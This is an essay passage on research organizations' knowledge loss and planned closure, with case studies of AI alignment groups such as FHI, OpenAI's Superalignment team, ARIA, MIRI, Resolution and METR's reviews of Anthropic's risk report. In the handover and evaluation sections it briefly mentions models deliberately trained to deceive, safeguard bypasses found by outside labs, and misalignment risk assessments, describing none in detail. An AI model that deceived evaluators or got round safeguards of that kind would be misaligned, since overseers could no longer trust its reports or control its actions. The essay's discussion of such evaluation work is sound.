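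The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and much of what its weapons designers knew is now in an archive. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) describes a library with its own archivists, historians and data engineers, and an AI search tool that covers more than two million documents. The library's most useful contents include the records of Rocky Flats, a closed factory in Colorado that documented every step in making thousands of plutonium warhead cores. Los Alamos still uses these records. The Fogbank factory, which belonged to the same weapons programme and also closed, did not leave good records.

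Even so, the laboratory relies on mentoring to pass on lessons that its documents don't contain. Its magazine is unlikely to print complaints about the archive, so the magazine's description is better evidence of what a serious effort involves than of how well the effort works.

### Measuring how fast organizations forget

The best measurements of lost know-how come from factories, where researchers can count the hours each product takes. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, used Lockheed's records for the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner it built between 1970 and 1984. Aircraft workers usually get faster with practice, and Lockheed's did at first. Plane number 112 took 226,000 hours of labour, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours per plane then rose again, even as the total number of TriStars Lockheed had built kept growing.

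In the usual learning model, experience is the number of planes built so far, which can't fall. Benkard allowed it to decay:

*experience this month* = *δ* × *experience last month* + *planes built last month*

If *δ* is 1, the company forgets nothing. The hours needed for a plane depend on experience raised to a power, *θ*. Benkard looked for the values of *δ* and *θ* that best reproduced Lockheed's actual hours. Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, which allowed him to separate the effect of total past output from that of recent output. Because efficiency could also have affected how many planes Lockheed chose to build, Benkard used outside influences on output, such as oil prices and world income.

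The best estimate of *δ* was 0.96, a loss of 4% a month. At that rate, only 61% of the company's experience would remain after a year without production. With Benkard's estimate of −0.63 for *θ*, the next plane would then need over a third more labour. Allowing for forgetting explained more than three-quarters of the variation that the usual model couldn't. A strike in 1977 didn't account for the rise in hours.

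Individual workers may not have forgotten much. Under Lockheed's union contract, filling one job could move as many as ten people into new positions, so a worker with years of experience might be doing an unfamiliar task. An organization can lose experience this way even if it keeps most of its staff.

Lockheed also introduced a shorter version of the plane, built in the same factories. Benkard estimated that only about 70% of the experience from the earlier version carried over. If a successor laboratory inherited 70% of its predecessor's experience and research followed the same curve, its output would start about 20% lower. In the earlier worked example with 10% drift, a 16% loss was enough to make the permanent institute the better choice. However, researchers don't repeat the same task hundreds of times, so the figure shows little more than that such a loss is possible.

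Other factories lost less know-how. Earlier studies had reported that American shipyards lost it rapidly during the Second World War, but Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the original records and found much lower rates of loss, possibly zero. At a car plant, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, found that workers were important for learning but did not hold most of the knowledge it produced. NBER's *Learning by Doing*, a summary of that research, reports that the plant's second shift started with fewer defects than the first, apparently because the newcomers benefited from what the plant had already built into its systems.

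A laboratory can do something similar by turning good habits into shared code, checklists and automated tests. But the car plant stayed open, whereas a closed laboratory's systems survive only if somebody else runs them. Nobody seems to have measured how fast a research group forgets.

### Foundations that spent everything

Several charitable foundations have closed on purpose. They gave money away instead of doing research, so their experience is most useful for planning what happens to staff and records.

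Atlantic Philanthropies is the largest foundation to have completed a planned closure. The duty-free retailer Chuck Feeney founded it in 1982, and its board decided in 2002 to spend everything. It committed its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020, after giving away about $8 billion. Researchers at Duke University followed the process in a series of reports. Atlantic told its staff years ahead when their jobs were likely to end, and paid extra to people who stayed until then.

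The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research organization, interviewed leaders of 11 limited-life foundations for *A Date Certain* (2017). The leaders had no standard procedure to follow, and they stressed telling staff and grant recipients early what would happen. Retention payments, severance and help finding work are common in such closures. Interviews with leaders are weak evidence of how well these measures work, because leaders have little reason to dwell on good staff who left early.

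A laboratory would find it harder than a foundation to keep the staff it needs until it closes. A foundation needs fewer people after its last grants, so it can let them go in stages, as Atlantic did over four years. But a laboratory needs its most employable engineers for the handover, just when other employers are trying to hire them. A bonus of three months' pay won't keep someone whom an AI company has offered double. The laboratory should therefore hand over each project when that project ends, so that an early departure does less damage.

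Atlantic's papers went to Cornell University, where Feeney had studied and to which the foundation had given almost $1 billion. Cornell has the money and a good reason to look after them. Atlantic also paid for a long-running fellowship programme with a base at the Rhodes Trust in Oxford. People who have closed foundations often wish they had started earlier to prepare grant recipients to manage alone and to record what the foundation had learned. By the last year, the people who could explain an old decision may already have left.

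Setting an end date didn't settle Atlantic's purpose. Around 2010 Feeney objected to its emphasis on advocacy and wanted more large building projects, and the foundation changed course with only a few years of grantmaking left. People who recommend end dates to guard against mission drift prefer to cite the John M. Olin Foundation. Olin, an industrialist, wanted it to close within about a generation because he had seen the Ford Foundation move away from its founding family's views. Olin's foundation was still funding conservative causes when it closed in 2005. But its leaders shared his politics and might have kept to them for 20 years even without a deadline.

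The Aaron Diamond Foundation is a case closer to scientific research. It spent about $220 million in ten years and closed at the end of 1996, but the AIDS research centre it had helped to found in New York carried on, which kept the scientists and their equipment together.

The Gates Foundation will be a much bigger test of planned closure, though it will provide little evidence about closing for many years. In May 2025 it announced that it would spend about $200 billion over 20 years and close on 31 December 2045. It has now moved its closing date earlier twice, first from 50 years after the death of its last trustee to 20 years after Bill Gates's death, and then to 2045. In January 2026 the foundation said it would cut up to 500 of its roughly 2,400 jobs by 2030 to limit its running costs.

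### What an alignment organization would hand over

An alignment organization has more to pass on than a foundation does, but in most cases passing it on should be easier than it was for NNSA. Rebuilding the Fogbank factory took years, while a successor with the right files can repeat many AI experiments in a day. The successor will also need some knowledge that was never written down.

| What the organization has | What it can publish or archive | What else it needs |
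|---|---|---|
| Code | Programs, settings and instructions | An engineer to keep them working |
| Data | Most datasets and experiment logs | A custodian for secret tests and private data |
| Models | Its own harmless models | A custodian for models trained to misbehave |
| Negative results | What failed, and under what conditions | Time and pay for someone to write them up |
| Access agreements | A copy of the contract, if its terms allow | The AI company's consent to a new holder |
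| Confidential findings | Usually only a brief public summary | A custodian whom the company accepts |
| Research judgement | Worked examples and comments on drafts | People who keep working with the successors |

Code is easy to publish but hard to keep useful, because the software around it changes. Paying a full-time engineer $250,000 a year to maintain it and answer questions for three years would cost $750,000, about 2% of a $35 million budget. Before closing, the organization should ask somebody who has never worked there to repeat its main experiments using only the files, so that the original staff can explain whatever goes wrong. If the government had tried this before it closed the Fogbank factory in the 1990s, it might have discovered the impurity while the experts were still there.

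Data should mostly be public, except for the questions a laboratory uses to test AI models for dangerous behaviour. If the laboratory publishes them, they may end up in the training data of later models, which would make the test useless. A custodian has to keep the questions secret and still let qualified people use them. UK AISI or a university with good security could do this.

Unlike nuclear archivists, outside researchers often depend on a model that belongs to an AI company, and nobody can repeat their experiments once the company withdraws it. A laboratory that runs such experiments should therefore save both its conclusions and the model's complete outputs, so that later researchers can at least check the analysis. It can usually release a small model of its own. A model it has deliberately trained to deceive people is useful for testing safeguards, but a custodian needs to control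 access to it.

**Negative results** cost the least to hand over and are probably the easiest to lose, because staff who are looking for jobs would rather finish a paper about something that worked. A funder could pay for two pages on each abandoned approach, stating which models the team used, what it tried, why it stopped and what change would justify another attempt. Explaining what would need to change would also address DARPA's worry that people who remember old failures discourage new attempts. A search tool like the one at Los Alamos could help successors find these notes among years of messages and logs, but it can't retrieve observations that staff didn't record.

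Access agreements may end when a nonprofit closes. A contract that lets a nonprofit study an unreleased model normally names the nonprofit, and the AI company may refuse to transfer it. The company's trust may also be limited to particular researchers or a particular secure computer system. Founders should ask for a transfer clause when they first negotiate access, while the company still wants something from them. If the company refuses, work that depends on that access can't be handed over, and a funder who cares about the work should put it in a permanent institute from the start.

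Confidential findings need the most care because publishing them could help attackers or break a contract. Suppose a laboratory discovers a way around a company's safeguards, reports it, and closes before the company fixes it. The company will then face no outside pressure to fix the problem unless somebody else knows about it and has the right to ask about it. The laboratory and the company could agree in advance on who will keep the finding, when to review whether it can be published, and who may see it before then. Otherwise, the contract may require the laboratory to destroy its copies when it closes.

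**Research judgement** leaves with the people who have it. They can record why they chose one experiment over another, and comments on old drafts may teach a newcomer more than the finished papers do. But most of it still has to pass between people working on the same problems, as it does among weapons designers. To inherit a laboratory's judgement, a successor has to hire some of its researchers or send its own staff to work beside them before the closing date. Six months of shared work would cost far more than an archive, and the funder has to budget for it before anybody starts to leave.

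## The record of alignment organizations so far

No prominent alignment organization seems to have closed on a date it set in advance. Companies, a university and a public funder have shut some down, usually at short notice, and others are still open but now do different work. The table covers the best-known cases and one new organization, Resolution, which has taken in people from two of the older ones.

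| Organization | Purpose | Planned end | What happened | Main cause | People and work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | Learn to control AI smarter than people | Four-year goal, to July 2027 | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 | Its leaders left; it never got the promised computing | About 25 staff moved to other OpenAI teams |
| OpenAI's Mission Alignment team | Promote the company's mission | None known | OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 | Not public | Seven staff moved to other teams |
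| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Oxford | Study humanity's long-term prospects, including AI | Three years from 2005, extendable | Oxford closed it in April 2024 | Conflict with its host faculty | Staff dispersed; one team had already become independent |
| ARIA's planned Safeguarded AI organization | Develop machine learning for AI with proven safety | Grant to end in 2027, organization to continue | ARIA cancelled the competition in November 2025 | Fast progress at AI companies | It never opened; ARIA turned to tools and cybersecurity |
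| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | At first, build smarter-than-human AI; from about 2003, make it safe | None | It put advocacy ahead of research from 2023 | Lost hope in research; growing public interest | Some of its researchers are now at Resolution |
| OpenAI | Make advanced AI benefit everyone | None | The nonprofit laboratory became a company under a nonprofit | Need for capital | Research continues beside a large business |
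| UK taskforce on advanced AI | Help the government understand AI's risks | No public date | It became a standing institute in November 2023 | Government decision | Work continued; some alignment researchers left in 2026 |
| Resolution | Find stronger grounds for trusting superintelligent AI | None | It opened in 2026 | Does not apply | It combines people from UK AISI, Timaeus and MIRI |

This section includes FHI and OpenAI because they employed some of the first people to do technical alignment research, though neither was ever purely an alignment organization. FHI's staff studied subjects ranging from pandemics to the far future, and OpenAI mainly builds and sells AI.

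### OpenAI's two teams

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023. It hoped to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. It dissolved the team ten months later.

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), about half a dozen people who knew the team's work all said that the team never got close to 20%. They spoke anonymously and OpenAI didn't respond, but Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, also said publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

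Nobody had defined the promise, and one of Kahn's sources didn't know whether it meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. A fifth of the computing a company already has also becomes a smaller share of its total as it buys more. If OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its July 2023 chips for the team and its total had then doubled every year, the team's share would have fallen to 10% after one year and 2.5% after three, without OpenAI breaking its promise.

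In practice OpenAI reviewed the team's allocation every quarter, even though the team had a four-year goal. Senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. According to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Funding that is always up for review also discourages exploration in Manso's model.

The team also depended heavily on its other leader, Ilya Sutskever. In November 2023 he voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever had no further role in running the team. Kahn's sources said nobody else on it had enough influence to win arguments about computing power. Most of the sources thought the shortages got worse after November, though one said they had been bad from the start. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining staff that it was moving them elsewhere in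 the company.

Leike went to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. The team had published experiments on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, which outsiders can still use. OpenAI also kept the team's central plan, which was to build an automated alignment researcher. It now hopes to get one from its wider effort to automate AI research, about eight months after Superalignment's four years would have run out.

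A team with a four-year goal needs four years of resources. A founder setting up a team inside a company should ask for a written commitment to a set number of chips or dollars per year, and should name someone outside the management chain who can complain if the company doesn't deliver them.

The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team shouldn't count as the loss of an alignment laboratory, despite the team's name. Accounts differ on whether it did alignment research. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes its purpose as promoting the company's mission, which is to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. When Altman announced the job of the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, in September 2024, he described work across the whole company, including on its culture. That isn't research into making AI systems pursue intended goals,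 although some of the seven members may also have done such research. OpenAI gave Achiam the title "chief futurist" when it closed the team.

### Nineteen years of a three-year project

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur. According to the institute's closing statement, the initial period was three years. Further grants kept it going for another 16.

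Short grants affected what the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) worked on. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that in the early years staff sometimes researched less relevant topics to pay the bills. The European Union paid for the institute's first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, from 2006 to 2008. Later a reinsurance company, Amlin, provided about a fifth of all the money FHI received up to 2016, for work on risk models in the insurance industry. Sandberg quotes a comment from the time that attributes the scattered research partly to the lack of future funding guarantees. FHI had this trouble from the start, while the American research centres had it after their main grants ended.

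In 2018 a £13.3 million grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) solved the Future of Humanity Institute's money problem, and the institute grew to about 40 staff. But in 2020 Oxford's philosophy faculty, to which FHI belonged, stopped it from hiring and raising funds. Much of the grant was still unspent when the university closed FHI in April 2024.

People disagree about who was at fault. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough reports that former staff thought the faculty wanted to throttle their work. They had invented a unit, "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it once took to get a small grant into their account. But a former colleague, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that FHI had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In his 2021 resignation letter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, criticized Bostrom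 for neglecting management and the university. In 2023 the university suspended Bostrom for several months while it investigated a racist email he had sent in 1996. According to Bostrom, the university said it no longer had the capacity to manage FHI, and that the email had nothing to do with the closure.

Sandberg accepts part of the blame, writing that FHI didn't invest enough in university politics. Both sides' accounts fit the evidence, but they describe a failed relationship with a host and are little help in deciding whether an institute should have an end date.

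The freeze shows what a bad ending looks like. For more than three years the staff had most of the disadvantages of a planned closure and none of the advantages. They couldn't replace colleagues who left, and nobody had given them a closing date, a handover budget or permission to plan. By mid-2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level, according to Ough. One researcher learned that FHI was closing from a university IT worker who had come to collect his computer.

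FHI's governance team, which had become the institute's largest, did much better by leaving early. It moved out of the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and is now the Centre for the Governance of AI. The rest of FHI also considered leaving the university, or moving to a college or the physics department, but staff valued their connection with Oxford. Bostrom later told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. If FHI's charter had required the board to consider every five years whether to close or move, the board would have had to do so in 2020, when FHI still had most of its people and a great deal of money.

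FHI used end dates successfully for individual jobs. Oxford makes it very hard to dismiss anyone, so the institute hired people for two or three years and extended the contracts of perhaps 30%, by Sandberg's estimate. Short contracts let it take chances on unusual candidates, as fixed terms do at DARPA. But they also gave Oxford a way to close the institute, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the ones that remained.

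Sandberg takes some comfort that FHI "did not live past its time", because organizations can lose their purpose and keep using resources. On the same page of the report, he writes that FHI could have achieved far more. The second judgement seems better supported. By 2024 other organizations had taken up most of FHI's subjects, which is a good reason to close, but the university didn't give that as its reason, and since 2020 it had kept FHI from starting much new work.

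### An organization that ARIA cancelled before it opened

In June 2025 ARIA, the British research agency, invited people to found a nonprofit for its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme aimed to use powerful AI inside a secure facility to produce narrower systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA would give one new organization £18 million to develop the programme's machine learning.

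The grant would run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, but ARIA wanted the institute to be permanent. Applicants had to plan for long-term funding and show that other funders would commit at least £3.6 million. They also had to explain how they would make features such as nonprofit status as hard to change as possible.

ARIA cancelled the competition before choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explains that each of the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the new organization was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. He told colleagues that he would probably fund none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

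Dalrymple's forecast about capabilities has held up well. AI agents now write a lot of mathematically checked code, including one of the independent checkers for Lean. If ARIA had gone ahead with its new nonprofit, the organization would have spent 2026 recruiting people to build things AI companies were already selling.

ARIA had also wanted the organization to set new standards for governance and security, with a board whose only duty was to make sure that decisions about the technology served humanity. The forecast isn't a reason to drop this half of the plan. If anything, more capable AI makes such an example more useful. ARIA could have funded a smaller organization for this work, but it doesn't discuss that option in its public explanation.

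The cancellation also affected other teams that were writing software tools for ARIA. Under the original timetable, they would have handed the code to the new organization for maintenance in August or September 2027. ARIA now plans to turn the tools into open infrastructure that anyone can use, but it doesn't appear to have named a permanent maintainer.

Quick cancellation hurt applicants too. ARIA had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals, and other applicants may have had no funding. A full proposal was 30 to 50 pages long and included conditional promises of outside money. Some founders must have put other plans on hold.

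ARIA treated its existing projects better. When it later dropped a second competition, for applications in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, it let the teams already at work finish on schedule and considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well. According to ARIA, the contracts for the software tools didn't change either. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, had worked on the programme since before it began, so ARIA avoided the problem DARPA has when a newcomer inherits someone else's project.

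This case is the best evidence in alignment for being willing to stop, but it provides little evidence about fixed closing dates, since any date written into a charter in June 2025 would have been too late. ARIA saved the money because a person with the authority to stop was watching the field and wasn't embarrassed to change his mind. A nonprofit's own director, with 20 staff to dismiss, would have found that harder.

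### Open changes and quiet ones

MIRI has changed its work more often than any other alignment organization. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent mind would be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute was working on alignment. MIRI says that from about 2006 it focused on building communities interested in rationality and existential risk. From 2013 it worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how intelligent systems reason and make decisions, and in 2017 it added a large engineering effort.

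In December 2020 MIRI's leaders announced that the 2017 effort had largely failed. They spent two years looking for a better approach. After ChatGPT appeared, politicians and the public became much more willing to discuss the danger of extinction. In 2023 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

MIRI published each change and its reasons, so none of this is mission drift. It also published the dissent of a staff member who thought that research was still what MIRI did best, and that it should aim its arguments at scientific advisers and AI companies. One reader predicted that MIRI would fail to influence politics and succeed only in discouraging technical researchers. The first prediction is hard to judge so far. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds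 It, Everyone Dies*, and several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had affected their thinking, but no government has agreed to a halt.

MIRI's history counts against setting an end date mainly to protect the founders' purpose. MIRI was founded to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI, which it now wants to stop. A rule that held the institute to its original purpose would have done harm, and the alignment field would have lost one of its first organizations.

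The case for requiring MIRI to seek renewal is stronger. Thanks to large gifts in 2020 and 2021, it didn't have to run a fundraiser for six years, so its donors had no regular occasion to decide whether they still agreed with it. Based on the spending range in MIRI (2025), the two years of searching cost about $11 million to $13 million, including some smaller research projects. When MIRI next held a fundraiser, in December 2025, it hoped to raise $6 million. Donors gave just over $1.8 million, which secured a $1.6 million matching grant. Donors may have disliked the new strategy, or it may only be that people who fund mathematics don't fund publicity. A renewal date in 2021 would have let donors choose between the two before the money was spent, but it might also have closed MIRI two years before its ideas became popular.

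MIRI still supports a small amount of technical alignment research, but its newer research is mostly on governance. *Announcing* (2026) lists six of its governance papers for a 2026 machine learning workshop.

OpenAI is harder to classify. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that promised to work without needing to make money for investors. In 2019 it created a company that capped investors' returns, because it needed far more money than donors would give. Since October 2025 that company has been a public benefit corporation, a business that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it and held about a quarter of its shares at the time of the change.

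Critics of OpenAI's changes in structure, including its co-founder Elon Musk, call them a betrayal of its original purpose. OpenAI responds that its purpose, making sure that advanced AI benefits everyone, is the same and only the means have changed. Both sides can cite the founding documents, which contain both that purpose and a promise not to depend on profit. On a strict definition, the changes aren't drift, because OpenAI announced them.

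The shortfall in Superalignment's computing is much better evidence of drift. OpenAI gave the team far less than the share it had announced for long-term safety research, and no public decision explained the difference. After the team closed, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a greater emphasis on testing models under development, which Kahn contrasts with theoretical work on making future, more powerful models safe. By then the change had already happened. Outsiders would have seen it earlier if OpenAI had published the team's computing share each quarter. OpenAI and its rivals could still do this for their present alignment work.

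The British government announced a temporary taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and turned it into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, that November. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, and some people feared a retreat from alignment. The institute's later grants for alignment research suggest that it didn't retreat, at least in what it funded. Although the institute was permanent, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, left with colleagues to start Resolution.

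### Where the people and the work went

Nobody has traced everyone who worked at these organizations, so talent continuity can't be measured for any of them. The available evidence is a list of well-known people who mostly did well. Ough reports where FHI's senior researchers went. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that tries to make AI safe, Toby Ord moved to another part of Oxford to study AI governance, and Anders Sandberg joined a new research centre. Others are at AI companies and in government. The junior researchers who left during the freeze are harder to trace, although Sandberg says they have "gone on to great things".

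As with the Danish research centres, the failures are probably missing from this evidence, because people who gave up on research after FHI are unlikely to appear in a magazine article about it.

Only some alignment teams have stayed together through a closure, merger or move. FHI's senior staff now work in different places. When OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, it kept the members but split them up. The Centre for the Governance of AI left Oxford as a team, and Timaeus's founders moved together when it merged with Resolution, a much richer organization that continues their research. A survey of closures would include Timaeus because it no longer exists as a separate organization. But no other ending in the field looks as good, which fits the evidence on inventors who moved together.

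MIRI's work on agent foundations is also continuing at Resolution. Gillen announces in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that a group of five will work in the same tradition. Three of them, Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, worked on agent foundations at MIRI. The group will study, among other things, how minds form concepts and whether game theory could have better foundations.

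A line of research can therefore continue after an institution loses interest in it, if a few people care enough and somebody will pay them. This research is easier to continue because it needs little equipment and no access to unreleased models.

Gillen doubts that the team's work will be useful if superintelligence comes soon, and thinks slowing the race is generally more important. MIRI's leaders believe much the same and moved most of their effort to advocacy. The two groups agree about the danger and the odds but now do different work in separate organizations. Splitting up may have served both better than a compromise inside one institute.

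FHI handed over its written work fairly well. Its output was mostly books and papers, which are easy to keep, and Sandberg wrote a long final report on what the institute had done and where it had failed. Even so, FHI lost the ability to update its website in 2022, two years before it closed. An organization inside a university should keep its web address, mailing lists and archives in the name of someone who would still control them after a dispute with the university.

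### Has anyone set a binding date?

No well-known alignment organization appears to be required to close on a set date. A small group might have such a date in a private grant agreement, but nobody keeps a register. Of the cases here, FHI had a first term that its funders could extend, Superalignment had a target, and ARIA offered a fixed-term grant but asked for an organization with no end date.

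Resolution could have been the first alignment organization to set a closing date, but it hasn't published one, and its grant announcement doesn't say how long the money should last. *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* explains that it opened as Sequent and changed its name two weeks later, after its founders discovered a start-up called Sequent that was about a month older. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, it had almost 30 staff within a couple of months and was looking for a chief operating officer, whose tasks would include raising about ten times as much money.

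Part of Resolution's grant depends on hiring, so a team that concluded early that its approach couldn't work would lose money as well as jobs. The founders seem to know about this danger, since the advertisement for the chief operating officer mentions sustaining "a culture of celebrating negative research results". That may not be enough if the next payment depends on recruitment. The funder could remove the conflict by promising not to reduce the total if a division closes itself for good reasons.

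Resolution's structure would make it easy to try setting end dates for research areas. A few research directors will each run their own area, with considerable freedom over hiring and direction, and the founders say the set of areas isn't fixed. They could give each area a term of, say, four years, and people would keep their jobs when a project ended. The agent foundations team, which also hopes to hire junior researchers later, would need a longer term than a team building software.

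The record of alignment organizations includes no planned expiry, so it can't show whether end dates work. Four of the eight cases ended because somebody else had power over them: OpenAI's managers twice, an Oxford faculty, and ARIA. The first three are evidence that a team should worry about who can close it. They are weaker evidence for the conclusions people sometimes draw from them, that alignment organizations don't last or that they need endowments. FHI, the Oxford case, couldn't hire even though it had plenty of money.

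### Work that comes back with every model

ARIA's current cybersecurity projects give teams work they can finish. Teams work in eight-week cycles to produce a piece of critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, and a separate team then attacks it. Once the software has survived the attack and a user has adopted it, the developers can move on to other work.

Checking whether a company's newest AI models are safe is a recurring job. In August 2026 Anthropic finished a long assessment of the risks from its models, one of a series. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of it in October for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.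 They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

A conclusion that depends on a model's limited abilities goes out of date as models improve. METR published this one three months after the date it applied to. A team could write an excellent review, complete its task and close, leaving the public with no assessment of the next model.

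Somebody also has to redo parts of the company's own argument for each new set of models. According to its table of contents, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case against hidden misalignment partly on experience with earlier models, and partly on the particular training of the models it covers and tests of those models. One limitation it lists is that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Experience with earlier models would then be a poor guide too.

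METR's workload that autumn included four substantial publications in a month, three of them about Anthropic. Two weeks after the first review, it published a second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR published a separate assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research on the same day. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update on model capabilities for the fourth quarter.

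Nikola Jurkovic and Beth Barnes are named on both the October review and the November update. Evaluators who have read several of a company's reports are more likely to notice when the company has changed an argument without saying so. A successor would have to learn the earlier arguments from the files.

They also have a working relationship with the company, which takes time to build. For the October review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or cut any part. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR says the changes it made after Anthropic's comments were minor and did not affect its conclusions. The November reviews came with much wider access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team access like an employee's, after several reviews over the previous year. Anthropic has also signed an accord in which AI companies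 promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so demand for such work should grow. If METR had been due to close in December 2026, Anthropic would have had little reason to open its systems to METR in October.

Permanent evaluators risk getting too close to the companies they evaluate. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess. This helps, but it doesn't remove the risk of capture that made William O. Douglas want to abolish regulators every ten years.

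Financial auditing has the same problem, and regulators address it by rotating auditors rather than closing audit firms. In the United States, the partner in charge of a public company's audit must leave that client after five years. European rules generally require large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with some extensions. An AI evaluator could similarly move its lead reviewer to a different company every two or three years, with an overlap of one full review so that the newcomer learns what isn't in the files. The field would need at least two evaluators with the skill and security to replace each other, but few organizations currently match METR.
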